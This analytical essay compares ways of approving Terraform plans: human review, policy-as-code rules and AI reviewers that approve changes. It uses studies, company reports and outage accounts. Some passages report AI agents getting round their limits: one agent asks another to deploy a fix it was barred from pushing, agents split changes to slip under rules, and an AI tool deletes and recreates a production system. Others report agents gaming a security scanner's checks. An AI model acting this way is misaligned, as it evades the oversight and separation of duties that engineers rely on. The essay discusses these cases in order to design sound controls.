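Most of the 14 failures were not real mistakes, so they are not strong support for reading plans closely. Eleven disappeared when Jouini showed the model the rules, which had required particular resource labels that the task never mentioned. Jouini traced the other three to faults in the benchmark. Jouini did not examine GPT-5.4's 28 failures in the same way, so the one-in-five figure is probably too high. Both models in the table also have newer replacements. The pattern should last longer than the percentages,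 because Terraform's checks will always remove the errors that are easiest to detect.

Valid plans can also contain security faults. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) had seven models each write 510 Terraform configurations across 17 AWS scenarios, then ran two security scanners, Trivy and Checkov, on those that passed Terraform's validation. When the prompt didn't mention security, only 4 of Claude Opus 4's configurations passed Trivy. When the prompt listed the required checks by name, 124 out of 134 passed. GPT-5.4 produced valid configurations more often than any other model tested, but with the same detailed prompt, only 24 out of 146 passed Trivy.

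Checkov is stricter, and even Claude Opus 4 passed it in only 31 of those 134 cases. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common failures under the detailed prompt were for missing features that many teams leave out on purpose: event notifications for storage, a copy of storage in a second region, and traffic logs for networks. The failures before the plan were also less serious than they sound. Of 413 valid configurations for which Terraform then couldn't produce a plan, 346 only lacked a value for a variable, which a real project would normally supply.

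All these tasks start from nothing, whereas most infrastructure work changes something that exists. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 edits to existing projects. The projects use AWS CDK, which describes infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, rather than Terraform. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of the edits at the first attempt. After a second attempt with test results and documentation, the best score was 65%, though Tarasova and colleagues warn that the error messages sometimes revealed the expected values. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. Most of the models made more syntax errors than logic errors, which fits the results for Terraform.

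None of these tests could have caught the mistake in the orders plan, because they check what the new code describes and include no live database that a careless rename could delete. Barrak and colleagues come closer by using a language model to label real changes. They estimate that about 15% of the agents' refactorings, which are meant to reorganize code without changing what is deployed, might destroy or replace a resource that holds data. The estimate is tentative because the sample used to validate the labels contained only three destructive changes. It also doesn't show that agents are worse than people. Across all types of change, the destructive label was more common among human pull requests (8.5%) than among those where only the commits revealed an agent (4.5%).

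The case for close reading is that some errors get through and the code around them looks fine. This holds even if AI-written Terraform is no worse than human-written Terraform.

### False alarms in a build pipeline

Summaries can also report dangers that don't exist. An example in Rao's account of adding a model to a company's build pipeline is closer to a plan explanation than the mistaken code comments described earlier. The model drafted release notes warning of a breaking change, the removal of the `/v2/search` endpoint from the company's API. The endpoint was still there, but the model had inferred its removal from a refactoring. Rao then limited the summaries to merged changes and required a person to sign off on new version numbers.

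The misleading explanation of the orders plan had the opposite error, because it described a deletion as a harmless reorganization. In both cases the title or shape of a change suggested the wrong interpretation, and the correct one could be found in a more reliable source, which was the running code for Rao and is the plan for a Terraform approver.

Even false alarms that nobody believes take up time when reviewers feel obliged to deal with every comment, as Rao's did. The model recommended a JavaScript testing tool for one project that used no JavaScript. Someone reviewing a Terraform plan could spend their time on five invented concerns instead of reading the deletions.

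Rao kept using the model. One of its suggested tests, which passed an empty list to a function, exposed a real fault, and its release notes sped up the handover to testers and product managers. This is one engineer's account of one company, and it doesn't concern Terraform plans. It shows how such a tool can fail, but not how often, because it doesn't count good and bad comments.

### What Amazon changed after its outages

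Press reports in early 2026 suggested that Amazon had brought back human sign-off after AI tools contributed to outages. This is partly true.

In December 2025, an incident interrupted an AWS service. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that an AI coding tool had decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon blames a misconfigured role rather than AI and says the incident affected only a cost-tracking service in one region. But it lists "mandatory peer review for production access" among the safeguards it added afterwards. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't make clear whether the rule covers production access for an agent.

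The second case, from March 2026, concerns Amazon's shopping site and is disputed. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It also says only one of the recent incidents involved AI, and none involved AI-written code.

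Amazon does seem to have tightened review in general. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, that announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, which requires engineers to get two reviews before deploying a change. If that rule covers all changes, no matter who wrote them, it is compatible with Amazon's denial.

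These reports support having a second person approve a change, but they don't cover what that person must read, so they are weak evidence for reading plans unaided. The one incident that Amazon connects with AI is more relevant. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer had the tool's account of the wiki, and would have had to open the wiki itself to see that it was outdated.

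### More plans than people can read

The counterargument is that approvers already don't read long plans. The presenter in HashiCorp's webinar and Khan both missed open network access that was plainly visible in a plan, and neither blamed a summary. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Telling such people to read the plan may change nothing, while a model at least goes through all 43 entries every time.

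AI also adds to reviewers' workload. In the GitHub sample, agents' pull requests rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, according to Barrak and colleagues. The monthly total nearly tripled over the whole period, from about 12,700 to 35,400, so agents account for roughly a third of the increase. Their pull requests are also longer. The median was 302 changed lines for those where only the commits revealed an agent, compared with 71 for people's. Lines of code are a poor guide to the length of a plan, since a small edit to a shared module can change dozens of resources, but four times as much code is unlikely to be quicker to review.

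A small increase in the number of plans is enough to overwhelm a reviewer. In the queueing example from the previous section, going from five plans an hour to five and a half doubles the average time from request to decision, from one hour to two. At six plans an hour, the queue grows without limit, and the reviewer has to skim, get help or turn work away.

Scalr concedes that reviewers' attention doesn't grow with the number of changes, so it suggests reading the deletions first. A reviewer who does this can reach the orders database in seconds, and a plan that deletes nothing, triggers no actions and changes no outputs leaves much less to read. Reading deletions first helps less when a migration replaces sixty resources on purpose, because the one unintended replacement looks like all the others. Scalr also recommends writing an automatic rule for every fault a reviewer catches that a machine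 could have caught, so that nobody has to look for it again.

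## The case for approving by fixed rules

A team that writes a rule for every fault it catches, as Scalr recommends, will eventually have a program that does much of the reviewing. In *Safe Terraform auto-apply with conftest*, Bejarano (2026) proposes handling the growing number of plans by letting such a program, once tested, approve those that are safe to apply. People would review only the rest.

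Bejarano accepts AI as an addition to human review but argues against delegating the review to it. A model may approve a plan on one run and reject it on the next, audits may require a person's sign-off, and nobody is accountable for a decision that a model made.

Inconsistency matters most when the author is an AI agent that can simply try again. Suppose a model wrongly clears a particular dangerous plan 5% of the time, independently on each run. An agent that submits the plan *n* times gets it through at least once with probability

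> 1 − 0.95^*n*,

which is about 40% for ten attempts. A fixed rule gives the same answer all ten times. That may be the wrong answer ten times, but once someone has corrected the rule and added a test, the mistake shouldn't come back.

A rule also has an owner. The person who wrote it, usually with a colleague's approval, decided in advance that every plan of a certain kind may go through. The person who picked a model and wrote its prompt never made a decision that specific. The point about audits supports Bejarano's case less, since a rule isn't a person either.

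### From plan JSON to a verdict

An organization using policy as code sets its rules in advance, and a program applies them to every proposed change, as Adeniyi explains in *How to Govern AI-Generated Infrastructure with Policy as Code and OPA* (2026). Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free rule engine with its own language, Rego. Conftest, the tool in Bejarano's title, runs Rego rules on files from the command line.

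The pipeline saves a plan, converts it to plan JSON and passes the file to Conftest, which evaluates every rule. A rule produces a message when the plan violates it. If there are any messages, Conftest reports a failure and the pipeline holds the plan for a person to review. Otherwise, the pipeline applies the saved plan.

This rule lets through only plans that update resources in place:

```
package main

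allowed := {"no-op", "read", "update"}

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
  some action in rc.change.actions
  not action in allowed
  msg := sprintf("%s: a person must approve this %s",
                 [rc.address, action])
}
```

It goes through each resource in the plan and each action on that resource, and writes a message for any action outside the allowed set. For the online shop's orders plan it would produce two:

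```
module.db.aws_db_instance.main: a person must approve this delete
module.orders_db.aws_db_instance.main: a person must approve this create
```

Listing the allowed actions is safer than listing the forbidden ones. For example, a rule that checks only for "delete" would miss Terraform's "forget" action, which drops a resource from the state but leaves the real object running.

The firewall change is an update in place, so this rule ignores it. Other rules have to catch it. With settings that a cautious team might choose, five common kinds of rule would treat the plan's 43 entries like this:

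| Rule | What may pass without a person | What it stops in the orders plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed actions | Updates in place | Both database entries |
| Resource types | Subnets and similar parts of a network | Both database entries and the firewall rule |
| Tags only | Updates in which nothing but the tags differ | Both database entries and the firewall rule |
| Number of resources | Plans that affect at most 20 | The whole plan |
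| Environment | Plans for test systems | The whole plan, because this is production |

The tags-only rule removes the tags from `before` and `after` and checks that the remainders match. For many resources, the AWS provider also keeps a second list, `tags_all`, which adds any default tags to the resource's own. A rule that removed only `tags` would stop all 40 harmless corrections.

Terraform applies a saved plan as a whole, so the pipeline can't apply the 40 tag updates and hold back the other three entries. The author can either ask a person to review everything, starting with those three, or move the tag updates into separate pull requests, which also makes the original easier to review.

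### DoorDash's rules

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, turned to fixed rules after an accident in 2021, before AI agents were writing its infrastructure. In *How DoorDash Ensures Velocity and Reliability through Policy Automation*, Du describes a pull request whose plan would add 91 resources and destroy 92. Most of it looked like harmless updates to permissions and secrets, and two senior engineers approved the pull request. The change also deleted a database node and a cache cluster. Orders dropped, and the company spent an hour dealing with the problem, including restoring data from a backup. Du doesn't blame the reviewers and says "I probably will do the same" in their place.

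Du and Santos (2022), in a company article with the same title, published DoorDash's rule for such cases. It lists nine critical types of resource, including `aws_db_instance`, and requires the core infrastructure administrators to review any plan that deletes one. This rule would have stopped the orders plan. Another rule sends a change to the security team if it opens port 22 to the whole internet. It would not have applied to the orders plan's firewall change, which concerns the database's port.

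When a rule fails, a separate tool assigns the pull request to the team responsible for that rule. Du points out that the administrators then already know what to look for. The two engineers in 2021 had to find the deletions first.

The security team gained most from the plans that broke no rule. HashiCorp's *Terraform Code Reviews*, a summary of another DoorDash talk, describes developers who asked security for a review, waited, asked again, and then needed a fresh review because their branch was out of date. This could happen even for a few firewall rules. After the change, security no longer had to approve pull requests that broke none of its policies, which gave the team "a great deal of time back". None of these accounts gives a figure for the time saved or counts the accidents afterwards, but they show that a large company could work this way. The UK's Ministry of Justice, in *OPA Auto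 Approve*, describes a similar, still unfinished service for its own cloud platform.

The saving may be smaller for developers whose plans still need a person. In the earlier queueing example, five plans an hour reached an engineer who needed ten minutes for each, and the average time to a decision was an hour. Suppose two of the five are easy plans that take two and a half minutes each, and the other three take fifteen. If rules approve the easy ones, three plans an hour reach the engineer, who can now review four. By the same formula, the average is still 1 / (4 − 3), or one hour. The easy plans no longer wait, but removing them saves the engineer only five minutes of work an hour.

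### HashiCorp's position in 2026

HashiCorp also wants rules to check an AI agent's changes before they reach production, but it doesn't want them to replace human approval. "The agent can propose. It should not decide," HashiCorp writes in its guidance on AI-driven infrastructure. It reasons that an agent can generate a change, test it and retry until a wrong change passes the agent's own checks, so the change also needs checking by something the agent doesn't control. For that independent review, HashiCorp lists policy as code, outside checks and human approval, and says an agent should not be able to weaken the policies. InfoQ's *HCP Terraform Positions Itself as the Control Plane for AI-Driven Infrastructure* describes a similar arrangement at HashiCorp's competitor Pulumi, where the agent runs policy checks and then opens a pull request for a person to review.

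HashiCorp's advice is sound on the main point, because a check offers little protection if an agent can edit it. HashiCorp also sells the platform that runs these checks, so the advice suits its business.

How firm a rule is depends on its enforcement level. HCP Terraform supports three rule systems: OPA, HashiCorp's older Sentinel and its new Terraform policy. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* gives their levels, which use similar words for different things:

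| System | Only warns | Stops the run, but a person can override it | Stops the run until someone fixes the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terraform policy | Advisory | Mandatory overridable | Mandatory |
| Sentinel | Advisory | Soft mandatory | Hard mandatory, unless the policy set allows overrides |
| OPA | Advisory | Mandatory | None |

A "mandatory" rule is therefore final in Terraform policy, but in OPA anyone with the "Manage Policy Overrides" permission can override it. The names have misled users. In *Hard-mandatory policies can be overridden*, Florian describes finding, while preparing a customer demonstration, that a Sentinel rule set to "hard mandatory" could be overridden. HashiCorp says agents cannot bypass mandatory rules as long as they lack the override permission, so a team should check its agent's permissions.

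Terraform policy became generally available in October 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*). Engineers write its rules in Terraform's own configuration language, so they don't have to learn Rego. According to HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks*, the rules can also look up data while they run, such as a current list of approved images to check a server's machine image against, whereas Sentinel and OPA use only a fixed snapshot. A rule could in principle check for a recent backup, which the plan doesn't show, before allowing the plan to delete a database.

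If a rule looks up outside data, the same plan can get different verdicts as that data changes. Even a simple rule can give different verdicts on different days. HashiCorp's *Policy enforcement overview* suggests one that prevents new deployments on Fridays, so a plan that passes on Thursday would fail the next day. Anyone can trace that difference to a date or a piece of data, which they can't do when a model's verdict changes.

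Terraform policy can also check values that exist only after the apply, such as an identifier that AWS assigns, but by then Terraform has already made the change. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* explains that if a check fails at this stage, the team gets a notification and has to fix the problem by hand. This is adequate for a badly chosen port but not for a deleted database.

### Dangerous plans that pass

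Many published rules list known dangers, so they miss anything slightly different. *Policy-as-Code Gates for AI-Generated Infrastructure Changes* (2026) gives a rule that stops a plan from opening Redis, a data store, to the internet. It matches newly created resources of type `aws_security_group_rule` whose port range starts at 6379. The orders plan opens a different port, updates an existing security group rule instead of creating one, and uses the newer type `aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule`. Any of these differences would get it past the check. A security group rule that opened every port would also pass, because its range starts at 0.

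Open Policy Agent's Terraform tutorial takes a broader approach and scores the blast radius of a whole plan:

> score = sum of (weight × number of changes of that kind)

Deleting a group of automatically scaled servers adds 100 points to a plan's score, and creating one adds 10. Deleting a single server adds 10, and creating one adds 1. A plan passes if it scores below 30 and doesn't change permissions. But the tutorial gives weights to only those two types of resource, so the orders plan scores 0 and passes. The permissions check also fails, because it looks for resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, while the real types have longer names such as `aws_iam_role`. A team would adapt this teaching example, but it looks reasonable, and its output wouldn't show what the rules miss.

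Fixed rules can miss unknown values, because plan JSON leaves them out of `after`. A Rego rule that looks for `0.0.0.0/0` then has nothing to compare and produces no message, so the plan passes. Whoever writes the rule has to add a separate check of `after_unknown` that sends such plans to a person.

Such mistakes are common enough to study. Adeniyi ran the obvious version of a rule on the plan for a real, vulnerable repository, and it let through five of nine violations before Adeniyi fixed it. *RegoMender* (2026) collects 1,159 real defects in Rego policies and has AI agents repair them. The repaired policies passed the tests in 77.9% of cases. AI tools can help maintain rules, but a person still has to check the result. A person also has to check the output of the tools Chen announced for writing Terraform policies and converting old ones, since a converted rule that matches nothing would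 approve every plan.

Rules that list safe changes, like most of those in the table, work better when something unforeseen comes up, because it goes to a person. But a change on the list can still be unsafe. For example, AWS can use tags to decide who has access to a resource or which resources to back up. If the online shop had a permission that applied only to resources with the tag value `Network`, the first three rules in the table would still approve all 40 corrections to `network`, and somebody would lose access.

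An AI agent can also work around a rule without breaking it to get its change approved. Under a limit of 20 resources, the agent could split 40 updates into two pull requests of 20, and both would pass. Similarly, agents that repair code to satisfy a security scanner sometimes pass its checks without achieving their purpose.

When a rule blocks too much legitimate work, people learn to ask for overrides, and each override that nobody removes leaves a permanent gap in the checks. *Policy-as-Code Gates* recommends a short list of rules that block outright, warnings for the rest, and exceptions that each have an owner and an end date. It singles out false confidence as a failure, in which a team adds a policy step, sees green checks and assumes it is now safe.

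That failure matters more than any single bug. A green check means only that no rule produced a message, which also happens when a rule is badly written.

### Rules and explanations together

Fixed rules and explanations can also work together if code extracts the facts and the model only puts them into words. Kumar's tool does this with its own checks, and a team's policy rules could supply the facts just as well. For the orders plan, the model would receive three resource addresses, the action on each and the changed IP range. It could still invent a reason for the firewall change, so the comment should show the rules' messages above the model's text.

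The code has to extract the right facts. *Policy-as-Code Gates* includes a short script that summarizes a plan for the reviewer, but it prints addresses only for replacements. For the orders plan it would report 1 creation, 41 updates and 1 deletion, which adds nothing to Terraform's closing count. It also misses replacements that create the new resource before destroying the old one. Both faults take a line or two to fix, and the fix applies to every later plan.

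A model can also read the whole plan and look for dangers that the rules missed, such as a change to a tag that controls access. The team can let the model send a plan to a person but not release one that a rule has stopped. False alarms then take up some of the reviewer's time, but when the model misses a danger, the team is no worse off than with the rules alone, provided nobody treats the lack of a warning as approval. When the model finds a danger, the team can write a new rule and a test for it.

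## The case for letting AI reviewers approve low-risk changes

If a model can hold plans for review but can't approve them, a person must still review every plan that the rules stop. Some software companies now let AI reviewers approve changes on their own. They argue that people can no longer review every change properly, so AI should approve routine changes while people review the critical ones and check a sample of those the AI approved.

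Anthropic is one of these companies. Clinton, its deputy security chief, reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that, as of 2026, Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Once most developers were running several agents at a time, the company could move only as fast as people could review code. It now reserves human review for regulated or critical code and lets Claude review and merge some of the rest.

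In 2025, Anthropic's security engineers asked Claude Code about Terraform plans, and a person decided whether to approve each one. Under the 2026 process, people choose which kinds of change AI may approve. Clinton writes about code in general and never mentions Terraform, so the article's figures don't measure results for infrastructure changes specifically, and the security engineers may still ask about plans one at a time.

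### How Anthropic's AI reviewers work

When someone opens a pull request, several AI reviewers examine it automatically. Each has one narrow task and its own context (the text the model works from), which includes records of past incidents. Clinton prefers this to one reviewer with a long prompt for three reasons: the reviewers don't all miss the same problems, one can catch another's mistake, and none has to check for many things at once.

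The first two reasons hold only in part. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a fault 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but if they all miss it in the same cases, the rate is still 20%. Separate contexts prevent one reviewer's mistaken reasoning from influencing the others, but they don't remove gaps in Claude's knowledge, and at Anthropic, Claude usually wrote the change too. Narrow tasks also reduce the overlap between reviewers. If only the security reviewer checks firewall rules, no other reviewer can catch its mistakes about them.

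A reviewer that reports a problem must also write a proof that the problem is real. For the online shop's orders plan, the proof could cite the deleted database's address and the line `skip_final_snapshot = true`. As Anthropic gained confidence in the findings through these proofs, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Proofs reduce false alarms but not missed dangers, because a reviewer writes one only when it reports a problem.

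More comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers catch more of the serious faults. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reviewing with AI help raised more minor issues but no more severe ones. Clinton also gives a more relevant figure, which is that the automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and missed the rest. Those bugs had all reached production, so catching a third is a real gain. But Clinton doesn't explain how Anthropic worked this out, or whether the AI reviewers could see records of the same incidents during the test.

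Anthropic introduces each new AI reviewer in "shadow mode", a trial period in which it posts comments for a person to approve. Staff also try to slip malicious changes past it. Once a reviewer can approve changes, Anthropic logs every approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes.

Even so, a separation between agents can fail in ways nobody planned for. Anthropic had an agent that investigated incidents and could write a fix but not deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Human review stopped this. Clinton concludes that teams should limit what an agent can access, including other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

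Anthropic is stricter, advising its customers not to approve a pull request based on its AI reviewer's findings alone and to require approval from someone who owns the affected code. GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number of approvals, so a team that only sets that number may have dropped human review without noticing.

### Deciding what is low risk

The scheme depends on sorting changes correctly by risk. Clinton says Anthropic divides its code into risk tiers and always requires human approval for some entire codebases, but doesn't list the criteria. Other companies have published their criteria.

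Counting changed lines is the easiest way to sort changes by risk. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes tiers that determine how many AI reviewers examine a change. A change of up to ten lines in up to 20 files is "trivial" and gets one general reviewer and a coordinator. Anything over 100 lines or 50 files gets up to seven specialists, as does any change to a file whose path suggests security. In the orders pull request, the module rename that deletes the database changes only two lines, so on its own it would get Cloudflare's lightest review.

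North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, argues that the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A twelve-line database migration can lock a huge table and stop production, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. At North's company, Rewind, which makes backup software, more than a dozen specialist AI reviewers report findings, and ordinary tested code turns these into a risk grade and a decision. A policy file lists paths where changes always need human review, whatever the models find. AI drafted the list for each repository, and people corrected it.

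*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web hosting company Vercel, describes a simpler design. One model labels each change high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without a person. The model has to quote lines from the change before it gives the label, so that it doesn't rely on the title. This would help with a pull request called "tidy module names". But the model labels a change low risk when it finds no evidence of danger, and for a Terraform rename that evidence is in the plan rather than in the two edited lines.

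A team can also sort changes by fixed criteria. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six from Ona, which sells a platform for coding agents. A low-risk change has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and does not touch database migrations, protobuf files (which define data formats), infrastructure and build settings, login and permission logic, or audit logging. An automated check applies the criteria because engineers would be tempted to classify their own changes as low risk. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* describes sorting by file path alone. The list of risky paths is itself classed as risky, so only a person can approve a change to it.

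### The companies' results

*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that AI approves over 19% of the company's pull requests with no human reviewer. The AI reviewer consists of separate agents, one of which checks whether a change matches its stated purpose. In a test on old pull requests, the reviewer flagged a one-line text edit that looked harmless but contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. It does not approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review.

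Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, describes a similar system at Customer.io, a messaging company. The published results compare as follows:

| Company | Share that AI approves or clears | Failures reported | Infrastructure changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercom | Over 19% | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 | Not stated |
| Vercel | 58%, in one repository | No reverts among 671 | A person reviews them |
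| Rewind, in North | About 40% | No reverts or incidents in the early weeks | A person reviews them |
| Customer.io, in Bates | Over 60% | No incidents after 500 | A person reviews them |
| Ona, in Stark | Not stated | No figure | A person reviews them |

The companies reported these figures themselves, and several of them sell AI products. The counts are also too small to rule out rare errors. A reviewer that wrongly approved one change in 500 would still make no errors in 100 approvals about 82% of the time, and none in 500 approvals about 37% of the time.

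Most of the comparisons are also weak. Intercom says that downtime from outages caused by code changes fell 35% while deployments doubled, but this happened during a company-wide push for productivity, and nothing isolates the effect of AI approval. It also reports reverting 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of those written by people, but this compares who wrote the changes, not who approved them. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the ones that people still write may be the hard ones.

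When people at Rewind reviewed pull requests that the AI had approved, they agreed with about 99% of the approvals. However, they could see the AI's verdict, and people approve most pull requests, so a program that approved everything might also have a high agreement rate.

Vercel has the best evidence because it had a comparison group. It reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that a person reviewed anyway, and none of the 671 that skipped review. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and probably picked the ones they were unsure about. The difference could also be due to chance, since both reverts would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time if review made no difference. Vercel claims only that skipping review made no measurable difference, which the figures support. It had also decided beforehand to end the trial if reverts or rollbacks reached three times their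 usual rate, or if engineers turned against it.

The evidence that AI approval saves time is clearer than the evidence on whether it does harm. Ona's median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, although Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. The models cost little, from about five cents per change at Vercel to an average of $1.19 per review at Cloudflare.

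### What human review was catching

People who favor AI approval reply that the human review it replaces was often of little use. Before its trial, Vercel found that people had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. During the trial, one change was rolled back after an incident. The model had labeled it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it. Two senior engineers at DoorDash also approved the plan that deleted a database node.

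Intercom adds that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. This is weak evidence against human review, because people approved every change then, but it does show that human approval doesn't always prevent outages. An approval without comments doesn't prove that the review was careless either, since most changes may have had nothing wrong with them.

Letting AI approve routine changes might also improve how people review the rest. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of nearly 25. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27% of high-risk changes, up from 6%. But they rubber-stamped about 12% of those changes, the same as before.

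### Infrastructure teams

Vercel, Rewind, Customer.io and Ona all exclude infrastructure from AI approval, and Terraform files come first on Mirage's list of risky paths. Rewind has an AI reviewer for infrastructure code but uses it only to advise. The practices of the companies most willing to let AI approve changes are therefore evidence against letting it approve Terraform changes, at least for now.

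One reason is that they rely on reverts to undo mistakes. If a faulty page design reaches production, an engineer reverts the merge and the old page returns. But if the orders plan goes through and the shop then reverts the pull request, the revert repeats the harm. Changing the module's name back makes Terraform delete the new database, with any orders customers have placed since, and create another empty one.

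A rough calculation shows when a person's review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that a change the AI would approve is harmful, *q* the chance that a person would notice, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of the review. Human review pays for itself if

> *p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

If *p* is 1 in 500, *q* is one half and a review takes $20 of an engineer's time, the review is worth paying for only when the loss would exceed $20,000. Few styling errors cost that much, but losing a production database easily could. If people often miss faults, *q* is low, but a review is still worth paying for when the possible loss is large enough.

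A few infrastructure teams approve changes automatically, mostly by rule, as in the Ministry of Justice's service. Osterman (2026) announces in *Auto-Review Pull Requests* that Atmos Pro, a commercial Terraform tool, now approves a pull request when Terraform can plan every affected part without an error. The feature is on by default. It would approve the orders pull request, because Terraform can plan the deletion without an error. The bot's approval counts toward GitHub's requirements only if a team gives the bot the right to approve, and teams should think hard before granting that right.

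The clearest case of AI clearing Terraform changes is at javaBin, the volunteer-run Norwegian Java user group. After code reaches the main branch of its shared AWS infrastructure, a model reviews the Terraform plan. If the model rates the risk as high, the pipeline stops, and a board member can override the stop. Otherwise the pipeline applies the plan. Colleagues may have read the code beforehand, but according to the published description, no one has to approve the plan itself. If the model mistakenly rated the orders plan as low-risk, the pipeline would delete the database.

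javaBin limits the damage in other ways. According to javaBin's *CLAUDE.md*, a file of instructions for AI agents, people apply the organization-wide Terraform by hand. That part includes a permission boundary, which caps what other accounts may do and which the pipeline can't change. Application teams can create only resources whose names begin with their team's prefix. These limits hold even when the model is wrong, though they wouldn't stop a team's pipeline from deleting the team's own database. javaBin has published no count of plans that the model blocked or should have blocked.

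### Checking a sample

Anthropic relies on people checking a sample of AI approvals to learn whether the reviewers still work. If a fraction *p* of the approvals are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 in 500 approvals is wrong, a team has to check 1,497 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that the person checking recognizes every error. If they notice only half, they have to check about 3,000.

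Vercel's repository gets about 400 pull requests a week, and about 230 of them merge without human review. A team that merged changes without human review at that rate and checked one in ten afterward would need about 65 weeks to check 1,500. By then it would have merged about 15,000 such changes, with about 30 errors among them.

Weighting the sample of approvals toward riskier changes helps people find more errors. Suppose 1,000 approvals contain two errors, one of them among the 100 riskiest changes. Reading 100 approvals at random finds 0.2 errors on average, while reading the riskiest 100 finds one. This works only if the risk rating is right. A model that approves a dangerous change because it looks harmless can also rate the change as low-risk, so people seldom check it. Rating risk by fixed rules, such as putting every deletion in the riskiest group, would avoid this.

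Mirage has people review all AI-approved changes every week, rather than a sample, and use what they find to improve the automation. This avoids missing errors in unsampled changes, but a deleted database may have been gone for days by the time they look.

A team can test an AI reviewer sooner, and before any harm occurs, by planting faults. It could hide 50 dangerous changes among routine ones, such as a module rename without a "moved" block among forty tag corrections. If the reviewer stops all 50, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of faults like these. If one in 50 of the changes that reach the reviewer were dangerous in the same ways, at most about one in 800 would be both dangerous and approved. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault the team planted.

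## How accurately models read infrastructure changes

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how accurately language models explain Terraform plans. The closest studies have models read similar material, such as edited infrastructure files, scripts for other tools or ordinary program code.

"Reading a plan" covers four tasks, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. For the online shop's orders plan, they look like this:

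| Task | A correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| Restate the plan | Terraform will delete one database, create another and update 41 resources in place |
| Spot the danger | The deletion and the open firewall rule matter, and the 40 tag corrections probably don't |
| Judge the intent | The author wanted tidier names and probably not an empty database |
| Predict the harm | The shop loses its order records unless it has a backup, and services that need the database fail |

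### Restating a change

The best evidence on how well models restate a change comes from the GitHub study of AI-written infrastructure changes. To sort 231,151 pull requests, Barrak and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from September 2026, read the edited files and label each pull request by action, such as create, modify or refactor, and by kind of resource, such as network or storage. Two researchers labeled 240 pull requests by hand for comparison. The model got the action right in 85% of them and the kind of resource in 76%.

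Terraform prints the action and address of every resource in a plan, so a model explaining the plan can copy "will be destroyed" instead of working it out from the files. I therefore expect fewer errors of this kind.

 

The labeling was easier in another respect, because the model chose one label per pull request from a fixed list and so could not leave out the one entry in 43 that mattered.

### Spotting the dangerous item

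Studies show that models miss a larger share of security faults in long files than in short ones. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on scripts for Ansible and Puppet, two tools that configure servers. The faults included passwords written into the script and unencrypted connections. When the prompt only asked for a security analysis, GPT-4o found 80% of the faults in 169 short snippets from Stack Overflow, and Gemini found 71%. In complete files from GitHub, GPT-4o found 42% and Gemini found 51%.

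A more detailed prompt helped. It told the model to identify the tool, list the faults typical of it, then check the script for each one and give the line where it occurred. With this prompt, both models found at least 67% of the faults in the complete files. But on the short snippets, they got worse at noticing unnecessary administrator rights. GPT-4o found 7 of 19 cases instead of 12, and Gemini found 9 instead of 11. The sample is small and both models are old, but a team that rewrites its prompt should check each kind of danger separately, because the average can improve even when the model misses more permission faults.

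A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the test data. In *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, Ghorab and Saied (2026) trained four models, the largest a version of Llama 3, to recognize faulty Kubernetes settings. All four had a recall (the share of faults found) above 99% on data with many artificially injected faults, but recall was about 50% on whole files as people had written them.

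Even that 50% is hard to interpret. All four models scored between 49.7% and 50.8%, and if the figure is an average over faulty and safe files, a model that gave every file the same label would score exactly 50%, so the models may have learned almost nothing from whole files.

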